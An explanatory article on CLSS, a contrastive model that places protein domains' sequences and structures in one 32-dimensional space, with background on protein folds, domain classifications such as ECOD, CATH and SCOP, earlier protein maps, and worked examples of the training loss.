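# CLSS, a protein language model that joins amino acid sequence and three-dimensional structure

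## What was announced, and the biology it rests on

CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure) is a small neural network that turns a protein domain into a list of 32 numbers. A domain is a part of a protein that folds into a compact shape and recurs in different proteins. The network accepts either a domain's amino acid sequence or its three-dimensional structure, and is trained to give nearly the same 32 numbers for both. Similar domains get similar numbers, so the numbers work as coordinates. One version, CLSS-sub, also learned to place fragments of a sequence. In *Contrastive learning unites sequence and structure in a global representation*, Yanai, Axel and colleagues (2026) used these coordinates to map tens of thousands of domains, and the team's public viewer shows about 1.8 million.

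### The team, the dates and the claim in the news

The paper has five authors. Guy Yanai and Rachel Kolodny work in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Haifa, and Gabriel Axel and Nir Ben-Tal work in biochemistry and molecular biology at Tel Aviv University. Liam M. Longo is affiliated with the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science in Seattle. The paper lists Yanai's affiliation as Haifa, but some news reports put Yanai at ELSI, including the Taiwanese report *AI創新模型繪製蛋白質宇宙全貌 助攻藥物研發與演化研究* (何, 2026).

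The team posted a preprint on bioRxiv in September 2025, and the developers' PyPI page, *CLSS*, still links to it. PNAS received the manuscript on 17 November 2025, accepted it on 16 June 2026 and published it on 3 August. Press coverage began around 11 September 2026, about a year after the preprint, and some of it described the model as mapping billions of years of protein evolution.

The reference to billions of years comes from the paper's motivation. Its first sentence describes a map of the "protein universe", meaning the relationships between all proteins, as essential to understanding the forces that have shaped proteins over the past 4 billion years. The results are more modest and concern how well sequence and structure coincide in the map, how closely distances in it agree with experts' groupings, and how accurately the coordinates predict a domain's label. Evolution also seems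 to have become more prominent in the presentation. The abstract on the software page opens with our incomplete understanding of how sequence and structure interact, whereas the PNAS abstract opens with the emergence and evolution of proteins.

Longo's own comments, as 何 paraphrases them, are careful. Longo describes a tool for viewing the protein universe by sequence and structure at once, and is especially excited about a possible later use: such maps could uncover large-scale evolutionary patterns that are hard to find by conventional methods. Whether the stronger claim in the news is fair depends on what it means for two proteins to lie close together on the map, which takes some biology to explain.

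### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Cells use twenty standard kinds, and biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of letters. An amino acid in a chain is called a residue. A domain of 100 residues could in principle have any of 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130, and living things use only a tiny fraction of them.

Most protein chains fold in the watery interior of a cell. Residues with oily side groups tend to gather inside, away from the water, while the backbone of the chain forms hydrogen bonds with itself. This often produces α-helices, which are coils, and β-strands, which are stretched-out pieces of chain that lie alongside each other to form a sheet. The review *Advances in Protein Representation Learning* (2025) describes the usual four levels of protein structure: the amino acid sequence (primary), local patterns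 such as helices and strands (secondary), the three-dimensional shape of the whole chain (tertiary), and the assembly of several chains (quaternary). CLSS connects the first level with the third, one domain at a time, and does not cover assemblies of chains.

Many proteins contain more than one domain. The signalling protein Src, for example, has an enzymatic domain that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and two smaller domains that bind to partners. One of the smaller domains, SH2, occurs in more than a hundred human proteins, combined with various other domains. Because domains mix in this way, two proteins may share one domain by descent and have nothing else in common, so researchers who study protein evolution usually compare domains rather than whole proteins.

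The overall arrangement of a domain's helices and strands in space is its fold. At the coarsest level, folds sort into four structure classes, which Michael Levitt, who edited the CLSS paper for PNAS, introduced with Cyrus Chothia in 1976:

- All-α domains consist almost wholly of helices. Myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein of muscle, is one.
- All-β domains consist almost wholly of strands, as in the building blocks of antibodies.
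- In α/β domains helices and strands alternate along the chain, typically as a repeated strand–helix–strand unit. Many enzymes of metabolism belong here.
- In α+β domains both occur, but largely in separate stretches of the chain. Lysozyme, an enzyme in egg white and tears that attacks bacterial cell walls, is a standard example.

Although sequence largely determines structure, a map of protein sequences can look different from a map of protein structures. Yanai and colleagues stress at the outset that proteins with unrelated sequences can adopt similar structures, and that proteins with similar or even identical sequences can have radically different ones. A single molecule of the human signalling protein lymphotactin, for example, switches back and forth between two folds. Most of the difficulty of building a joint map comes from this many-to-many relation.

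### Common descent and convergence

Two proteins are homologous if they descend from a common ancestral protein. Proteins can be more or less similar, but they are either homologous or not. Biologists infer homology from similarity. If two long sequences agree at far more positions than chance would produce, common descent is by far the best explanation.

Sequence similarity becomes weaker evidence of common ancestry over time, as mutations accumulate until the sequences of two related proteins match hardly more than those of unrelated proteins. Structure usually changes more slowly, because mutations that disrupt the fold tend to disrupt the function too, and selection removes them. Human myoglobin and leghaemoglobin, an oxygen-binding protein from the roots of beans and related plants, have the same amino acid at fewer than a quarter of their positions, yet both have the same arrangement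 of helices around the same iron-containing group. This makes structure appealing for studying very old evolutionary events, because it can preserve a resemblance that the sequence has lost.

But structure is also less reliable evidence of common descent than sequence, because similar structures can evolve independently, which is called convergence. The best-known example among proteins is a pair of enzymes that cut other proteins, chymotrypsin and subtilisin. Both cut with the same three amino acids in nearly the same geometry, but chymotrypsin has an all-β fold and subtilisin an α/β fold, so it is very unlikely that they inherited the resemblance from a common ancestor. Convergence is harder to tell from common descent when two proteins share a whole fold but have dissimilar sequences. A small bundle of helices, for example, is an easy shape for a chain to form, so separate lineages may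 have evolved it independently. Experts who classify domains have to make a judgement in such cases, and the CLSS team tested the model against three databases that record these judgements (ECOD, CATH and SCOP).

### Measured and predicted structures

Until a few years ago, protein structures were scarce because researchers had to determine each one in the laboratory, which could take months or years. They mostly did this by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, and more recently by imaging frozen molecules in an electron microscope. Sequences, which come from reading DNA, were far cheaper and more numerous.

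AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, changed this by predicting a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Its makers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Meta took a second step, according to the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2026), by building its predictor ESMFold (2022) on a protein language model called ESM-2. Predicted structures now far outnumber measured ones. An atlas generated with ESMFold's successor holds more than a billion, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

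CLSS learned from one million domains in the ECOD database, which holds both measured structures and AlphaFold2 predictions. A training set that covers so much of the protein universe would hardly have been possible without the predictions. But a predicted structure, unlike a measured one, is not evidence independent of the sequence, because another neural network produced it starting from that sequence. Training on predicted structures therefore means partly matching a sequence with something computed from it. This probably matters little for ordinary, well-folded domains, where AlphaFold2 is usually accurate. It matters more for a protein like lymphotactin, which has two folds, because AlphaFold2 will typically return only one of them, so the other never enters the data.

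### Protein language models and masked prediction

A protein language model applies the methods of text language models to amino acid sequences. The glossary of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) classes these models as foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that others adapt to particular tasks. It distinguishes them from other foundation models by their training data, which consists of many protein sequences from which the network learns patterns in how proteins are built and what they do. This definition is slightly too narrow for CLSS, which also takes in structures, but it fits ESM-2, and CLSS began its training from the weights of a small ESM-2 model.

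The usual training method is masked prediction. The program takes a real protein sequence, hides some of the residues, and has the network assign a probability to each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position. The penalty at a position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct amino acid. A network that has learned nothing and gives all twenty amino acids equal probability has p = 0.05 and a penalty of about 3.0. If it gives the correct one p = 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. After each batch of sequences, the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and it repeats this over millions of proteins. This is called self-supervised training because the hidden residues serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data.

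Predicting hidden residues in a sequence can teach a network about a protein's shape because the shape constrains which residues are likely at each position. A position buried in the core nearly always holds an oily residue. Two residues far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein, and then a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so a network that has learned the pairing predicts better. ESMFold is good evidence that networks learn about structure this way, because it predicts structures from what ESM-2 learned by masked prediction on sequences alone. ESM3, a later and larger model that CLSS uses for its structure inputs, is also trained to predict hidden pieces of structure, encoded as discrete symbols.

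Masked prediction is well suited to modeling the replacement of one amino acid by another, but less suited to the insertions and deletions that also occur in protein evolution, because these change the sequence's length. In *Permuted Evolutionary Tuning Improves Protein Language Modeling for Variant Effect Prediction*, Shoer, Adams and colleagues (2026) continued training the language model ProtT5 on a different task, which uses pairs of related sequences. They then compared its predictions of mutations' effects with benchmark data. The rank correlation rose only from 0.397 to 0.432 for replacements, but from 0.215 to 0.491 for insertions and deletions. Much of the weakness on insertions and deletions therefore came from the training task rather than the sequences. CLSS also gets further training, but with a different aim, so that training may not correct this weakness.

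### Embeddings and how to compare them

CLSS uses the internal state from which a language model makes its guesses, not the guesses themselves. For each residue, the network computes a long list of numbers. Averaging these lists over the whole chain gives a single list for the protein, called its embedding. The small ESM-2 model from which CLSS started produces 480 numbers per protein, and CLSS reduces them to 32. No single number has an assigned meaning such as "fraction of helix", and only comparisons between embeddings carry information.

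An example with two numbers per protein shows how a comparison works. Take three proteins with the embeddings A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (−0.8, 0.6). To get the dot product of two embeddings, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

- A · B = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- A · C = 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0
- B · C = 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.28

By this measure, A and B are very similar, A and C are unrelated, and B and C point in somewhat opposite directions. All three vectors have length 1 (for A, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1), and CLSS scales its embeddings in the same way. The dot product therefore always lies between −1 and 1, and it and the ordinary distance d between two points each determine the other, since d² = 2 − 2(a · b). A and B are 0.28 apart, A and C are 1.41 apart, and B and C are 1.6 apart. With 32 numbers, the calculation is the same, but the sum has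 more terms.

Embeddings of this sort reflect descent, at least in an easy case. Teraoka (2026) used ESM-2 embeddings to compare the proteins of the zebrafish with those of a closely related species, *Danio aesculapii*. The comparison covered 51,086 pairs of orthologs, which are proteins that the two species inherited from the same gene in their common ancestor. It measured cosine distance, which for vectors of length 1 is one minus the dot product. The median distance was 0.000487, compared with 0.04 for A and B in the example above, and randomly matched proteins were much further apart. This was an easy test because Teraoka identified the orthologs by sequence similarity, and most sequences differ little between such close relatives. An embedding that captured only sequence similarity would pass just as well. The test also doesn't show what happens with proteins that diverged billions of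 years ago.

### Two kinds of similarity in one space

With these terms the problem that CLSS addresses can take a more exact form. Let s₁ and s₂ be the embeddings of two domains computed from their sequences, and t₁ and t₂ the embeddings of the same domains computed from their structures. Putting both kinds of input in one space means making s₁ lie close to t₁, and s₂ close to t₂. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

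d(s₁, s₂) ≤ d(s₁, t₁) + d(t₁, t₂) + d(t₂, s₂).

Suppose the two domains have the same fold but unrelated sequences. Then d(t₁, t₂) should be small, say 0.2. If each sequence lies within 0.1 of its own structure, the two sequences can be at most 0.4 apart, even though they share hardly any letters beyond chance. The sequence half of the network must therefore have learned to recognise the fold from the letters. If the sequences are similar but the folds differ, a few changed letters must move the sequence embedding far. If the same sequence has two folds, training cannot fully succeed, because identical input gives identical output. The single sequence point must lie far from at least one of the two structures, unless the network places the structures close together despite their different shapes.

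It was therefore unclear whether one space could represent similarity in both sequence and structure for proteins in general, or whether the difficult cases would prevent this. Even a space that did so would not by itself establish how proteins evolved. Two domains may be close together because they share an ancestor or because the same shape evolved twice independently, and CLSS was trained only on sequences and structures, without evolutionary trees or dates.

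## How relations between proteins were mapped before

Researchers had been mapping protein space for decades before CLSS, and all of them had to deal with pairs of proteins that look related in sequence but not in structure, or the reverse.

### Mismatches between sequence and structure

The more common mismatch is a shared fold with unrelated sequences. Russell and Barton (1994), in *Structural features can be unconserved in proteins with similar folds*, compared 607 pairs of proteins with similar structures. Some pairs also had similar sequences, some shared a function but not a similar sequence, and some shared only the shape. The shapes could also match loosely, with as few as 30 percent of the residues forming a common core.

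Conversely, some proteins have similar sequences but different structures. Structural biologists often assume that similar sequences have similar structures, so they thin out the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, by removing proteins whose sequences resemble one already in the set. In *Sequence-similar, structure-dissimilar protein pairs in the PDB*, Kosloff and Kolodny (2008) questioned this practice and built a database of pairs that violate the assumption. They warned that thinning by sequence can mask important information about structure and function. The risk is greatest in homology modelling, where a researcher models an unknown structure on that of a protein with a similar sequence.

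Sometimes a single protein has two different structures. Haemagglutinin, from the surface of the influenza virus, refolds when its surroundings turn acidic. In other cases a mutation changes the structure. Kolodny, Pereyaslavets and colleagues (2013), in *On the Universe of Protein Folds*, describe two engineered proteins that differ in a single amino acid. One is a bundle of three helices and the other is a four-stranded sheet with one helix, and 85 percent of the residues change their secondary structure. True cases are so rare that a model could get all of them wrong and still do well on average. Some apparent cases are errors. Cong, in *Structural differences between proteins with similar sequences*, traced part of the mismatch to problems with the sequences or structures themselves.

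### Where alignment stops finding relatives

To compare two sequences, a program writes one above the other, inserts gaps where they improve the match, and counts the positions that agree. Two unrelated sequences agree at roughly 6 percent of positions by chance, and more when the program can add gaps. As a rule of thumb, biologists treat medium-sized domains as homologous if more than 25 percent of their residues are identical. They call the range around and below that figure the twilight zone, where distant relatives and unrelated pairs get overlapping scores.

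Two refinements help. One is the E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance in a search of the whole database. An E-value of 0.002 means that about one search in 500 would produce a match that good by chance. The other is to compare profiles instead of single sequences. A profile records how often each amino acid occurs at each position among a protein's known relatives, so comparing two profiles can show that a position is always oily in both groups, even where the two original sequences have different amino acids. But a profile can't be built without known relatives, and even the similarity between profiles fades once proteins have diverged enough.

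Structure lasts longer than sequence partly because many sequences fit the same fold. Kolodny and colleagues describe large regions of sequence space that map onto a small region of structure space. Neighbouring sequences in these regions differ by a single mutation, so a lineage can replace most of its amino acids one at a time while keeping the same fold.

Comparing structures is also difficult because there is no agreed method. Programs search for the parts of two domains that superimpose best, but they balance the length of the matched part against the closeness of the fit in different ways, so they give different results for which domains are similar.

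### Hierarchies: SCOP, CATH and ECOD

Ben-Tal and Kolodny (2014), in *Representation of the Protein Universe using Classifications, Maps, and Networks*, sort the earlier overviews into the three kinds in the title. Classifications have been by far the most used. Domains go in, usually with their structures, and nested groups come out. The levels of the three main databases correspond roughly as follows:

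| What the members of a group share | SCOP | CATH | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of helix and strand | Class | Class | – |
| Rough arrangement in space | – | Architecture | Architecture (A) |
| Arrangement and path of the chain | Fold | Topology | – |
| Possible common ancestor | – | – | X-group |
| Probable common ancestor | Superfamily | Homologous superfamily | H-group |
| Common ancestor and same path of the chain | – | – | T-group |
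| Clear sequence similarity | Family | – | F-group |

The databases differ in how much of the classification is done by hand. Alexey Murzin built SCOP in the 1990s by looking at structures one by one and judging whether their cores matched, and he could ignore up to half of the residues. Christine Orengo's team built CATH mainly with programs and decided by hand where the results were ambiguous. ECOD, from Nick Grishin's group in Dallas, started from a version of SCOP. Cheng, Schaeffer and colleagues (2014), in *ECOD*, compared every pair of its domains, then inspected the high-scoring pairs by hand. They also weighed evidence that a similarity score leaves out, such as unusual structural features, the residues that bind a cofactor (a small molecule that a protein needs to work) and published arguments for common descent.

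One of their examples is an enzyme that attaches methyl groups to the ribosomal protein L11. It takes them from a cofactor called SAM, and the domain that binds SAM is a sheet of seven strands between layers of helices. Its place in ECOD, from the top down, is this:

- Its architecture contains domains with a similar sandwich of sheet and helices, whether related or not. ECOD has only 20 architectures, and its makers concede that the choice between them is sometimes subjective.
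- Its X-group, number 2003, contains domains that may share an ancestor.
- Its H-group, 2003.1, contains those for which the curators consider common ancestry established. Among them are the Rossmann domains, which bind a different cofactor, NAD(P). SAM and NAD(P) have one half in common, adenosine, and both kinds of domain hold the cofactor with a glycine-rich loop and an acidic residue.
- Its T-group leaves the Rossmann domains out. They have six strands, in the order 321456, whereas the methyltransferase has a seventh wedged in between, in the order 3214576, and running the opposite way.
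- Its F-group contains only domains with recognisably similar sequences, as a rule the members of one family in the sequence database Pfam.

SCOP puts the methyltransferases and the Rossmann domains in different folds, so it doesn't show that they are related. CATH puts them in the same topology but in different homologous superfamilies. The difference comes from the order of the levels, since SCOP lets relatives share a superfamily only if they have the same fold, while ECOD puts common descent above the path of the chain.

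Programs placed most of the domains in ECOD, although it is described as expert-curated. In the 2013 version, curators had placed 15,969 of the 317,021 domains, and programs had attached the rest to these by similarity. The lowest level, the F-groups, is fully automatic.

### What nested groups hide, and what they are good for

Experts also disagree on how to divide proteins into domains and group them. According to Kolodny and colleagues, SCOP and CATH draw similar boundaries for only 70 to 80 percent of their domains. More than 94 percent of the domain pairs that share a SCOP fold also share a CATH topology, but only a third of the pairs that share a CATH topology share a SCOP fold. Much of this difference comes from how domains are assigned to groups. SCOP in effect requires a domain to resemble the group as a whole, while CATH in effect accepts a domain that resembles any one member,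 so a chain of small steps can join very different structures.

A deeper objection is that nested groups divide a continuous space into discrete categories. Each domain gets exactly one place in the hierarchy, even if it shares a large segment with domains placed elsewhere. Such similarities across folds are common in both SCOP and CATH. Cheng and colleagues found 53 H-groups whose members came from two or more SCOP folds, 151 folds in all, so SCOP had put some related domains in different folds. ECOD corrects those cases, but it still can't represent a segment shared by two different X-groups. Yanai and colleagues add that a few nested levels give a very coarse measure of distance. For example, all pairs of domains that share an architecture but not an X-group count as equally far apart. SCOP's curators designed a successor, SCOP2, as a network in which a residue can belong to several groups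 at once.

Despite these inconsistencies, Kolodny and colleagues conclude that folds are very useful even if their definitions are arbitrary. Curators have already divided the chains into domains and compared the structures, so others can build on that work. A biologist with an uncharacterised protein can look for clues to its function among well-studied members of its group. Classifications have also revealed patterns, such as a few "superfolds" that account for a very large number of sequence families. That pattern appears in both SCOP and CATH, so it doesn't depend on how the groups are defined in either database. The disagreements between the databases matter for the tests of CLSS, however, because no model can match all three perfectly.

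### Networks of shared segments

A network has no boxes. Domains are points, and a line joins two of them if they are similar enough. Nepomnyachiy, Ben-Tal and Kolodny (2014), in *Global view of the protein universe*, built one from 9,710 SCOP domains, no two with more than 70 percent sequence identity. They compared the structures all against all, which for that number means about 47 million possible pairs, and joined two domains if they shared a segment that passed three tests:

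- It had to be long enough, for instance 75 residues.
- Its two copies had to be similar enough in sequence, for instance at 30 percent of positions. Similar amino acids counted as well as identical ones, so this was a mild requirement.
- The two copies had to superimpose closely, for instance with a root mean square deviation of at most 2.5 ångströms. This is the square root of the average squared distance between matching residues, and an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.

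With lax thresholds, 97 percent of the domains formed a single connected component, and with very strict ones the network fragmented. At thresholds in between, it had two distinct regions. Most α/β domains, in which helices and strands alternate, formed one large connected region, while the other three structure classes mostly split into islands that corresponded roughly to SCOP folds. A path of lines connected 77 percent of all pairs of α/β domains, but only 10 percent of all-α pairs, 6 percent of all-β pairs and 8 percent of α+β pairs. Exceptions include most immunoglobulin-like domains, which are all-β but which the *Supplemented Information for "A global view of the protein universe"* places in the large connected region.

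The match between islands and folds is less impressive than it looks, because the team chose the thresholds that best reproduced SCOP's folds. The α/β result is stronger evidence because the team searched for such thresholds in each class separately, yet still found none that kept each α/β fold together while separating it from the others. The criticism that hierarchies divide a continuous space is therefore well supported for α/β domains and much weaker for the rest.

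Networks can show similarities that a hierarchy misses, including segments reused in different folds. *Bridging Themes* later traced such segments between 73 X-groups. But networks don't show how similar two domains are, because a pair that barely passes the tests gets the same line as a near-identical pair. A path can also connect two domains that have nothing in common, as when domain A shares one segment with B, and B shares a different one with C.

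### Maps with coordinates

In the third kind of overview, each protein is a point in two or three dimensions, and distance stands for dissimilarity. The classic method, multidimensional scaling, starts from a table of the dissimilarities D between all pairs and looks for positions x that reproduce them as closely as possible, for instance by minimizing the sum of (|xᵢ − xⱼ| − Dᵢⱼ)² over all pairs. Liisa Holm and Chris Sander made such a map from structural comparisons in 1996. In 2003, Jingtong Hou and colleagues at Berkeley made a three-dimensional map of the known folds, which Rinaldi, in *Mapping protein folds*, presented as a way to see trends in the evolution of proteins. Ben-Tal and Kolodny report that the four structure classes generally occupy different regions in several such maps.

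The domains A, B and C from the end of the network discussion can't be mapped accurately this way. Suppose that A and C are each 0.2 from B but 1.0 from each other. No three points can have these distances, because two points that are each 0.2 from B can be at most 0.4 apart. The recipe above instead places the points on a line, with B in the middle, 0.4 from both A and C. The two related pairs then appear twice as far apart as they should, and the unrelated pair, now 0.8 apart, appears closer than it should. Adding dimensions doesn't remove this particular problem, because the triangle inequality holds in any number of dimensions, including the 32 of CLSS. Dividing proteins into domains reduces it, because a single domain has less room for two unrelated segments.

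Size was also an obstacle, since a table comparing 31,155 domains with one another has about 970 million entries. Osadchy and Kolodny (2011), in *Maps of protein structure space reveal a fundamental relationship between protein structure and function*, avoided such a table by giving each domain its own coordinates before comparing any of them. They described a structure by how often each of about 400 standard backbone fragments occurs in it, much like describing a text by its word counts. They then used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the counts vary most, which required only a 400 × 400 table. Proteins were unevenly spread on the resulting map, and one region, mostly of α/β domains, had an unusually wide variety of functions. CLSS takes a similar approach but uses 32 learned numbers instead of 400 counts.

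Any reduction to two or three dimensions can create patterns that the original distances lack, so observations from a map need to be checked against those distances. Most early maps also used structure alone, so two proteins with the same fold appeared close whether or not their sequences were similar. Golan Yona and Michael Levitt, however, made maps from distances that combined sequence and structural similarity. More recent tools have made mapping routine for single protein families. Arcadia Science's *ProteinCartography* (2023) gathers the relatives of a chosen protein, compares their predicted structures and plots the result with t-SNE, a method designed mainly to keep close neighbours together.

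### The scale since AlphaFold2

Predicted structures have enlarged all of this work. Schaeffer, Medvedev and colleagues (2024), in an update also titled *ECOD*, describe a version with 1.8 million domains, 41 percent of them from AlphaFold2 predictions. The predictions added many new sequence families but no new H-groups or T-groups, because the team chose to add only families at this stage. Schaeffer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ECOD domain classification of 48 whole proteomes from AlphaFold Structure Database*, processed the complete protein sets of 48 species. A program confidently assigned 66 percent of the residues to a domain in a known H-group. Most of the rest were in flexible stretches or in regions that AlphaFold2 had predicted with low confidence.

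*Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains* (Lau, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest catalogue so far, which uses CATH. Lau and colleagues ran three programs over more than 200 million predicted structures and kept the domains on which the programs agreed. They found nearly 365 million domains, over 100 million more than sequence methods find. About 80 percent resemble something already in CATH, counting domains that have no match themselves but share a sequence cluster with one that does. The rest may be new folds, very distant relatives of known folds, or wrong predictions. After filtering, 7,427 clusters looked both well folded and new, but Lau and colleagues say that no exact boundary separates a new fold from a highly divergent version of an old one.

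In *Domain classification of archaeal proteomes reveals conserved fold repertoire*, published on 18 September 2026, Schaeffer, Pei and colleagues looked for novelty in the archaea, single-celled organisms that have supplied few of the measured structures. They classified 124,075 proteins from all the major archaeal lineages and found domains from 987 of ECOD's 2,457 X-groups. The number of H-groups known from archaea, bacteria and eukaryotes alike rose from 746 to 1,326, while the number known only from archaea went from 34 to 39. Many groups that had seemed absent from archaea had not been sampled there. Structure also helped reveal distant relationships, as 63 percent of the domains that matched no other by sequence had a structural match.

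About a fifth of the proteins had no confident classification. Most of these resembled a known fold too weakly to pass the threshold, and fewer than 0.1 percent of all the proteins were well folded and unlike anything known. This makes it unlikely that many archaeal folds remain undiscovered, but doesn't rule it out. A further 5 percent of the proteins had low-confidence structure predictions, and an unfamiliar fold might well be among them because AlphaFold learned from known structures.

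## How the model is built and trained

The joint training of two neural networks, one for sequences and one for structures, determines what the 32 coordinates of CLSS measure. Nobody specified this in advance.

### From a domain to 32 numbers

The sequence encoder began as a small ESM-2 model. According to the developers' model card, Hugging Face's *CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure)*, it was the 12-layer version, with 35 million parameters (adjustable weights). According to Hugging Face's *ESM*, ESM-2 is a Transformer, which means that each layer recalculates the numbers for every residue from the numbers for all the residues in the chain. An alanine in the middle of a helix therefore ends up with different numbers from an alanine in a loop. The last layer produces 480 numbers per residue, or 57,600 for a domain of 120 residues.

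The domain's structure, a file of atomic coordinates, goes into the structure encoder from the small open version of ESM3, a model made by the company EvolutionaryScale. This encoder has 1.4 billion parameters, about forty times as many as the sequence encoder, and produces 1,536 numbers per residue, or 184,320 for the 120-residue domain.

Both sides then go through the same steps:

1. The program averages over the 120 residues. This leaves 480 numbers on the sequence side and 1,536 on the structure side, however long the domain is.
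2. A single linear layer reduces these to 32. Each of the 32 outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and training sets the weights.
3. The program scales the result to length 1 by dividing every number by the square root of the sum of their squares. With two numbers instead of 32, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).

The linear layers are tiny compared with the encoders. The sequence layer has 480 × 32 = 15,360 weights, and the structure layer has 1,536 × 32 = 49,152.

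Averaging makes domains of different lengths comparable but dilutes local features. If two domains of 120 residues differ only in a loop of 10, that loop contributes a twelfth of the average, although it can also affect the numbers that represent other residues through the Transformer's layers. *CCPL* (2023), a related contrastive method, compares sequence and structure residue by residue as well as protein by protein. CLSS compares only the averages, which is enough for a map with one point per domain.

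### Where the design comes from

Before joint training, the outputs of the two encoders are unrelated. Different teams trained them on different data, so the fifth number from one does not correspond to the fifth number from the other. *S‐PLM*, a similar model that started from a larger ESM-2 and an image-processing network, illustrates this. Its developers plotted the embeddings of 25 randomly chosen proteins in two dimensions. Before contrastive training, the sequence embeddings lay in one area and the structure embeddings in another. Afterward, the two embeddings of each protein had moved together, and those of different proteins had moved apart.

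The method comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and was trained on 400 million images with captions. Each training step took a batch of these pairs and adjusted both encoders to bring each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model could classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without having been trained on a list of categories. For CLSS, Yanai and colleagues replaced the images with protein structures and the captions with amino acid sequences.

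They also froze one side, a step that Google researchers introduced in 2022 as LiT (locked-image text tuning). The Google team locked the weights of an already good image encoder and trained only the text encoder to match it, which worked better than training both. They thought this was because the text encoder only has to learn to read out what the image encoder already represents, so the image representation stays intact.

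CLSS locks its structure encoder, ESM3, during training. ESM3's 1.4 billion parameters stay fixed, and only the sequence encoder and the two linear layers change, about 36 million parameters in all. Yanai and colleagues say this is meant to inject structural information into the sequence side. The structure side can still adapt a little, because its linear layer determines which combinations of ESM3's 1,536 averages it passes on, but nearly all the learning happens in the sequence encoder. Locking ESM3 also saves a lot of computation, since the program never has to work out how to change it.

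The disadvantage is that CLSS inherits any weaknesses of ESM3. If two different shapes have the same 1,536 averages, no linear layer can separate them. The sequence side is easier to improve, because a newer encoder could replace ESM-2. One candidate is ESMC, which, according to its PyPI page, learns more than ESM-2 about long-range structure as models grow.

### One million domains without labels

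The CLSS team drew its one million training domains at random from ECOD, which contained 898,379 domains from measured structures and 746,349 that Schaeffer and colleagues had found in AlphaFold2 predictions. If the sample kept those proportions, about 45 percent of the training structures are predictions.

A random sample of ECOD overrepresents some of the proteins in nature and underrepresents others. The predicted domains come from 48 species, 16 of them model organisms such as the zebrafish and 32 linked to disease, such as the malaria parasite. Only one of the 48 is an archaeon. The measured structures are of proteins that researchers found interesting and could study in the laboratory, and they include many near-identical entries, because laboratories often determine the structure of the same protein several times. Groups that are common in this data influence the layout of the map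 more than rare ones.

The team trained the model on 950,000 of the domains and kept 50,000 for validation, which they used to compare versions of the model and choose its settings. They split the data at random, so a validation domain may well have close relatives or near-copies in the training set. Yanai and colleagues kept these overlaps on purpose, though researchers usually remove them when testing how a model handles unfamiliar proteins. They argue that a model for mapping protein space has to train on an exhaustive sample of it, and they wanted the most common families to shape the space. This is reasonable for a map, but the validation results, and the settings based on them, apply to familiar kinds of domains.

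CLSS was trained without any group labels from ECOD or CATH, but it still depends on ECOD because the start and end of each domain were taken from that database.

Training ran for 80 epochs, or passes through the 950,000 domains. Each step used 1,440 domains, with a minibatch of 180 on each of eight A100 graphics processors. There were about 660 steps per epoch and 53,000 in total. The run took about four and a half days, or 36 processor-days, which is within the means of many university groups.

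### The contrastive loss

Within a minibatch, the program compares every sequence with every structure. Let n be the number of domains in the minibatch (here 180), sᵢ the sequence embedding of domain i, and tᵢ its structure embedding. In CLSS-sub, sᵢ comes from a random piece of the sequence instead of the whole. The dot products sᵢ · tⱼ form a table with one row per sequence and one column per structure, and the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The program divides every entry by a number τ, the temperature, and then turns each row into probabilities with the softmax function:

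pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢ · tⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢ · tₖ / τ)

Here exp(x) means eˣ, and k runs over all n structures in the minibatch. The result pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to structure j as the partner of sequence i. The loss L is the average penalty over the n rows:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln(pᵢᵢ)

The loss is the same −ln(p) as in masked prediction, except that the network must pick one structure out of 180 instead of one amino acid out of 20.

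A minibatch of three domains is small enough to work through by hand. Take the two globins from the discussion of common descent, myoglobin and leghaemoglobin, together with a domain from an antibody, and suppose that at some point in training their dot products are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Myoglobin structure | Leghaemoglobin structure | Antibody structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin sequence | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
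| Leghaemoglobin sequence | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Antibody sequence | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

With τ = 0.5, the myoglobin row becomes 1.8, 1.4 and −0.2. The exponentials are 6.05, 4.06 and 0.82, which add up to 10.92. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075, so the penalty for this row is −ln(0.554) = 0.59. The penalties for the leghaemoglobin and antibody rows are 0.63 and 0.26, and the loss is the average of all three penalties, 0.49. A model that gave all three structures equal probability would have a loss of ln(3) = 1.10.

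The formula also determines how each embedding should move. Leaving aside the scaling to length 1, the direction that lowers the penalty fastest for the myoglobin sequence s₁ is

(1/τ) × (0.446 t₁ − 0.371 t₂ − 0.075 t₃),

where 0.446 is 1 − 0.554. Training therefore pulls the sequence towards its own structure, pushes it hard away from the leghaemoglobin structure, and pushes it slightly away from the antibody structure. The coefficients always add up to zero, so the total push equals the pull. The program passes this direction back through the sequence encoder and changes the weights accordingly. For the structure embeddings, it can change only the linear layer.

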